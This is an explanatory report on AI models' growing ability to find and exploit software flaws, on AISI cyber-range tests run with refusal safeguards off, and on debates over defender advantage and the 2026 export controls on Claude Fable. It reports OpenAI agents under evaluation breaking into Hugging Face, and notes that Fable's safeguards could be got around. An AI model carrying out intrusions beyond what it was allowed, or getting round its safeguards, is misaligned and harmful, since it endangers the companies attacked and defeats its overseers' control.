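Exploits can also help defenders before they repair a flaw. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of certain file servers over the network. The model's working exploit showed that a standard defense did not cover this code, which made the repair urgent. Carlini and colleagues might have assumed from the source code alone that the defense would block any attack.

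Less public evidence exists on AI-written fixes than on AI-found flaws, but the OpenSSL case is encouraging. For five of the 12 vulnerabilities, OpenSSL adopted patches that AISLE's system had proposed. People at both organizations reviewed the patches first, so Rohlf's human check was still in place.

### Writing exploits

Rohlf considers simple web flaws easy to exploit because the exploits are short and public and an attacker can keep guessing, which are much the same reasons he gave in 2024. Memory-safety flaws are much harder. The attacker has to arrange the program's memory so that a stray write lands somewhere useful, get past defenses such as ASLR, and often keep the program running afterwards. The flawed code alone does not contain enough information to do this, so a model may have to study the program as it runs.

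Rohlf concluded that the best models of 2025 could not produce such exploits "in a zero-shot manner", apparently meaning straight from a prompt, without experimenting on the target. He expected the models to help with parts of the job, such as choosing reusable components or building test setups.

For about half a year, this was true even of agents that could experiment. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and came close in another 29 attempts. The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws. The target lacked the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain an attack like this, so none of these exploits could have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself.

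Rohlf's zero-shot limit may still technically hold, since Mythos Preview ran and debugged its exploits instead of writing them in one go, but the limit no longer matters much in practice. The model studied the running program and combined known techniques, as Rohlf said would be necessary, but it did the whole job rather than parts of it. On Linux, for instance, it used one flaw to find where the core of the system sat in memory, a second to read a data structure and a third to change one, which gave it full control from an ordinary user account. Anthropic had nearly a dozen such chains of two to four flaws.

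Its engineers also reported that some of them with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. This anecdote involves people who work at an AI company, but it is closer to a test of how much AI helps novices than anything in the later study by Xiao and colleagues.

Defenses still stopped the model in some cases. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. The FreeBSD attack succeeded partly because several standard protections happened not to apply. Ptacek's colleague was therefore at least partly right about layered defenses.

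Benchmarks give a more systematic picture. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report two that outside researchers designed:

| Benchmark | Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Run the attacker's code using one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym | Do the same for 898 known flaws in many programs, within two hours and with security protections off | 157 | 15 |

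In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored only 39 percent on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. Part of the gap may exist because exploits for older flaws are public and the model may have been trained on them, a problem Rohlf raised in 2024. The newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, 39 percent on recent browser flaws is far more than Rohlf's 2025 article would suggest.

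### Attacking a whole network

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

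AISI then built harder networks. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one, Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

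The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any account in the company's Windows domains. Their goal was to obtain the stored form of the administrator's password for the research department. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised new techniques, built or repaired their own tools and combined what they learned from different systems. This is the strongest evidence against Rohlf's view that agents can do only what existing tools allow. It also suggests that models can now handle problems that arise between systems, although AISI was not specifically testing for business-logic flaws.

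The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. Automated protection ran on the computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer computers.

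It is hard to say how much a security team on duty would change the result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives the model 100 percent on individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 52 percent on evasion, or avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent on evasion, so the new model barely improved at the skill that AISI's unmonitored network tested least. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

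## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and what policy should follow

An AI model that can break into a simulated company can also show a real company where its own network is weak. Rohlf expects the second use to matter more. He gave most of his reasons in his October 2024 essay on the security dilemma and added another in a short post, *The definition of cyber "defense"* (2025). Put together, the argument has four steps:

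1. Attack is cheap and defense is expensive. Small states with few resources regularly break into organizations in the United States.
2. AI can automate skilled work for both sides, and defenders save more because they have more of it to do.
3. "Defenders" include the engineers who write and test software, so AI can help remove flaws before anyone has a chance to attack them.
4. As defenses improve, attacks cost more. Opportunistic criminals such as ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, then have less reason to bother.

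Third, Rohlf complains that people in AI governance debates often use "defenders" to mean only those who monitor running systems for intrusions and respond to them. Anyone who thinks of defense this way is likely to see a model that finds flaws as a weapon, while a developer sees it as a way to test a program before releasing it.

Rohlf states the second step as a belief without explaining it, and it is weaker than it looks. Suppose it costs $1 million to protect a company and $10,000 to attack it. If AI halves both costs, the defender saves $500,000 and the attacker only $5,000, but defense still costs 100 times as much as attack. The balance shifts only if AI cuts the cost of defense by a larger fraction, or if defenders get more out of what they save. The broad definition of defender gives the best reason to expect this, since a developer who removes a flaw before release protects every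 future user.

In April 2024 Rohlf claimed that the potential uplift for defenders was "orders of magnitude larger" than for attackers, which literally means at least a hundred times as large. He gave no measurement to support this, though in the same post he criticized Fang and colleagues for publishing without enough data. By October he was making a much weaker claim, "significantly more", which is easier to defend.

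### Whether better defenses would price out criminals

Rohlf thinks even partial adoption of AI defenses could drive out less sophisticated attackers. Imagine a gang that spends $5,000 on each attempt and collects $100,000 from one victim in ten, for an average profit of $5,000 per attempt. If better defenses reduce its success rate to one in 25, it loses an average of $1,000 per attempt and has reason to stop. But if AI also cuts the cost of an attempt to $2,000, the gang makes an average profit of $2,000.

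Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts that this second effect will be large. It argues that AI will turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals "an outsized advantage". Agents can have this effect without being better hackers than people, because speed or scale alone can make them useful. Rohlf's argument holds only if defenses improve faster than attacks get cheaper, and he doesn't estimate either rate.

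Partial adoption also works better against gangs that pick victims at random, because they will meet more good defenses and earn less. Gangs that can scan the internet for weak targets will skip the protected companies and attack the rest, and AI probably makes scanning easier too.

### The delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix

The most common objection to Rohlf's view is that people install fixes slowly. Arun Koshy (2024) raised it three days after Rohlf's post on one-day vulnerabilities, in a reply on the security mailing list Dailydave. He wrote that the speeds of exploits and patching are what matter, and that he saw the humans who do the patching losing the race.

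By 2026 several prominent practitioners were saying much the same. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. A few weeks later, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an industry veteran said in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that fixing flaws was the real problem.

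*LLMs ending attacker defender stalemate*, a blog post by the consultancy ControlPlane and so a weaker source, reports that roughly 29 percent of vulnerabilities are exploited within a day of disclosure. Defenders take much longer to test a patch and install it across their systems. ControlPlane also notes that exploitation was speeding up before LLMs were widely used, so AI can't be the whole cause.

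Rohlf's broad definition of defense answers part of this objection, since nobody has to install a patch for a flaw that a developer removed before release. But this doesn't protect software already in use, such as the software on the airport computer that Ellis described. AI could help rewrite old software, as Rohlf forecast in 2021, though someone would still have to approve the change and take the machine out of service. Rohlf concedes that even the best defenses are ineffective if people don't adopt them or use them properly.

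He also concedes that AI models may "produce more attack surface than they secure". If companies use AI to write far more software, they could end up with more flaws in total even if each program has fewer.

Some specialists think attackers are ahead for now. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, from April 2026, says that LLM agents "in their current state" favor attackers, which leaves open a later advantage for defenders. Andrew Lohn's advice to consider each aspect of cyber operations separately is useful because a company that ships new software every week and a hospital with 15-year-old equipment could easily get opposite results from the same model.

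### What real attacks show so far

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has attended AI policy meetings since 2022, made the best case that attackers have gained little. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he argued in June 2026 that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks. If a shortage of zero-day vulnerabilities had been holding attackers back, he reasoned, the new supply should have caused a sudden jump in attacks. Many intrusions go unnoticed, but attackers who stay active in a network are occasionally detected, so a large increase should have left some trace.

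Saxe attributes this to the fact that attackers could already get in. In his experience, testers hired to break into a company's network succeed alarmingly often. He gives no figures on breaches, but his account fits Google's testimony that month, in which the company described only one confirmed case of criminals using AI for a zero-day exploit.

The same explanation is a problem for the optimists, because if attackers don't need new zero-days, then finding and fixing zero-days won't stop many attacks. Saxe therefore hopes for a broader defense, in which a hundred agents for every human security engineer would correct bad settings and close exposed systems as well as fix bugs. He says this will take enormous work on the systems built around the models, so he is forecasting products that mostly don't exist yet.

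Other evidence points to growing danger, though much of it consists of warnings. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models capable of overwhelming government and business defenses were months away. The following month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which showed that agents could breach a real company without a criminal directing them.

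In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter that said there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The letter predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. It also urged companies to fix existing weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*). Several signers sell AI or security products and stand to gain from more spending on defense, but the letter's advice is close to Rohlf's, although the signers are much more worried about attackers than he was.

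### The security dilemma

Rohlf's October 2024 essay is mainly about what might go wrong if he is right. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another. The second state arms itself in response, which alarms the first, and both may end up less safe. Rohlf credits Ben Buchanan's book with applying the idea to cyber operations.

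AI makes the problem worse because it is dual use. Suppose one country builds agents that search its own power grid for flaws and write exploits to confirm them. A rival would see agents that can break into power grids and would have no easy way to check whether they are meant for defense or attack.

Rohlf also warns that stronger American defenses could provoke other states. Many states rely on cheap hacking for espionage and military operations, which lets small states compete with much larger ones. If AI made American networks far harder to enter, these states would lose that access even if nobody attacked them. They might race to build or steal AI of their own, and the conflict could spread beyond computers. He compares the change to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which made surveillance harder without ending it. Ordinary criminals might give up while the most capable state hackers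 adapt.

Rohlf thought it plausible that whichever state dominated computing hardware and expertise would have a "near permanent lead". That looks less likely now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, have almost caught up with the best proprietary ones. Rohlf's view may have changed too. In a November 2025 post on Root Cause, he described an "Agentic Sufficiency Curve", the point where a state or company has enough specialized AI chips for a given kind of problem. After that, the bottleneck is the ordinary processors needed to run its agents. A country past that point would presumably gain less from buying more AI chips.

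Rohlf wants policymakers to encourage defensive uses of AI without provoking rivals, through international cooperation and possibly new norms. He doesn't propose a specific one. One possible norm, a ban on AI agents that can write exploits, would also remove a way to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

### Restricting AI tools

Rohlf's main objection to restricting AI tools is that this could slow down security teams "while doing nothing to prevent offensive uses". In 2024 he had good reason to think restrictions wouldn't stop attackers, because the attacks in Fang and colleagues' studies were old and he thought it safe to assume that bad actors already had similar tools.

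That assumption was harder to make in April 2026, when Anthropic had a model that could do things no public model could. A restriction can at least delay attackers who have nothing as good. How long it delays them depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines why the usual safeguards often fail once a model's weights are released. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful to attackers, so governments can no longer limit the capability to friendly users. If so, Rohlf's objection is stronger in late 2026 than it was in April.

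Ng goes further and says the Hugging Face case shows that open models "make cyber defense easier". One incident can't establish this in general, because the next attacker can use the same models.

Rohlf has written surprisingly little about open-weight models, given that his employer released some. The index of his site up to November 2025 lists no posts about them, or about any particular company's or government's assessment of AI risk. Readers therefore have to infer his views on open models from his general opposition to restricting tools.

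A middle course is to give defenders access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. IAPS, a policy institute that wants governments to treat such models as an urgent national security risk, calls this "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. It gives large companies time to repair widely used software, and so avoids much of the harm that Rohlf expects from restrictions. But Rohlf defines defenders broadly enough to include nearly everyone who writes software, and most of them are left out. Saxe explicitly objects to this exclusion. He wants access for junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students, noting that academics did the foundational work on fuzzing.

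### Stolen models and chips that enforce rules

Access rules also fail if someone steals a model's weights (its trained parameters), since the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. On the June 2025 podcast, Rohlf and Miles Brundage discussed how to protect weights for about 28 minutes, twice as long as they spent on whether AI favors attackers or defenders, according to CSIS's timestamps. They also covered "AI security doomerism" and incentives for companies to secure their systems, but the CSIS summary does not record who argued what.

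More is known about his views on controlling chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and some policy researchers want chips to have built-in features that help enforce such rules. Rohlf (2024) examined these hardware-enabled mechanisms in an April 2024 post. In the basic design, a chip checks for a digitally signed license before it runs a large training job, then reports its usage to the license issuer. He compared this to the technology that stops people from copying films.

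He thought a secure version would be difficult to build because the chip's owner may be the attacker. A government that has bought thousands of chips can sacrifice some of them while it looks for a way around the lock. Putting the mechanism in hardware makes it harder to defeat, but raises the cost of each chip and takes up space that could be used for computing. Software is cheaper and easier to update, but often contains the same memory-safety flaws as other programs.

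Rohlf cares most about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If one software flaw unlocks every chip, the attacker pays only once. But if each chip has its own secret key that someone must extract with special equipment, unlocking a thousand chips costs about a thousand times as much as unlocking one. Rohlf thought a useful mechanism would have to be close to the second case and "near perfect". Every sufficiently powerful chip would also need one, or buyers would choose chips without one.

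He did not reject the idea, and he recommended two think-tank reports that proposed it. He was more skeptical of the reasoning behind it. Governments use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities, and they often treat capable models as dangerous. Rohlf wrote that people mostly assume larger models are unsafe and almost never support this with data. The 2026 results on exploits provide some of the data he wanted, though they measure what models can do, not how much computation went into training them.

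Controls on hardware can also affect software. In a May 2025 Bluesky post, Rohlf noted that, under one interpretation, a US rule on Huawei's AI chips would deter most capable companies and individuals from helping open-source projects support those chips. He thought this side effect might be intentional.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government soon provided a test case for these arguments when it restricted Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, and on June 12 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to require a license for its public distribution. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to the Commerce Secretary, said this appeared to be "a significant new application" of those powers to AI. The government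 reversed the controls within three weeks.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the government acted after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and amid concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the White House seemed alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept for a vulnerability, which helps defenders test their patches but also gives attackers a head start.

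The case for the controls rests on Anthropic's own judgment. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and said probably no developer could prevent this completely. If getting around them is easy, releasing Fable is not very different from releasing Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. The dispute is therefore partly about how hard the safeguards are to get around, which researchers can test.

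Stamos organized an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. This is very close to Rohlf's position, but it is unclear whether he signed, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the controls. Three months earlier, Stamos had warned that AI was finding bugs faster than people could fix them. That warning is consistent with the letter, because someone who expects attackers to do well in the short term may be especially keen for defenders to have the best tools.

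Saxe thanks Rohlf at the end of his essay against the ban, saying that Rohlf convinced him of the argument's "basic shape" but is not responsible for it. He argues partly from history. People raised similar fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Each time, he says, the argument that openness helps defenders won because it was correct. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a person using Metasploit still needs considerable skill, while an AI agent can supply much of that skill itself. Saxe accepts that locking down a model may one day make sense if the evidence supports it.

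Other critics worried about effects beyond computer security. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes foreign governments' alarm about relying on American AI that the US government might cut off without warning. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may divert money and attention from repairing weak infrastructure.

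The controls did not last long enough to show whether Rohlf was right that restrictions leave attackers unaffected. They did take a tool away from defenders, as he had predicted, though nobody seems to have measured how much work this delayed. The reversal did not restore full access. After the Hugging Face break-in, Stratechery's *Autonomy and Innovation* said that government directives still "effectively banned" defenders from using Fable or OpenAI's Sol for cybersecurity, and that their best alternative was a Chinese model.
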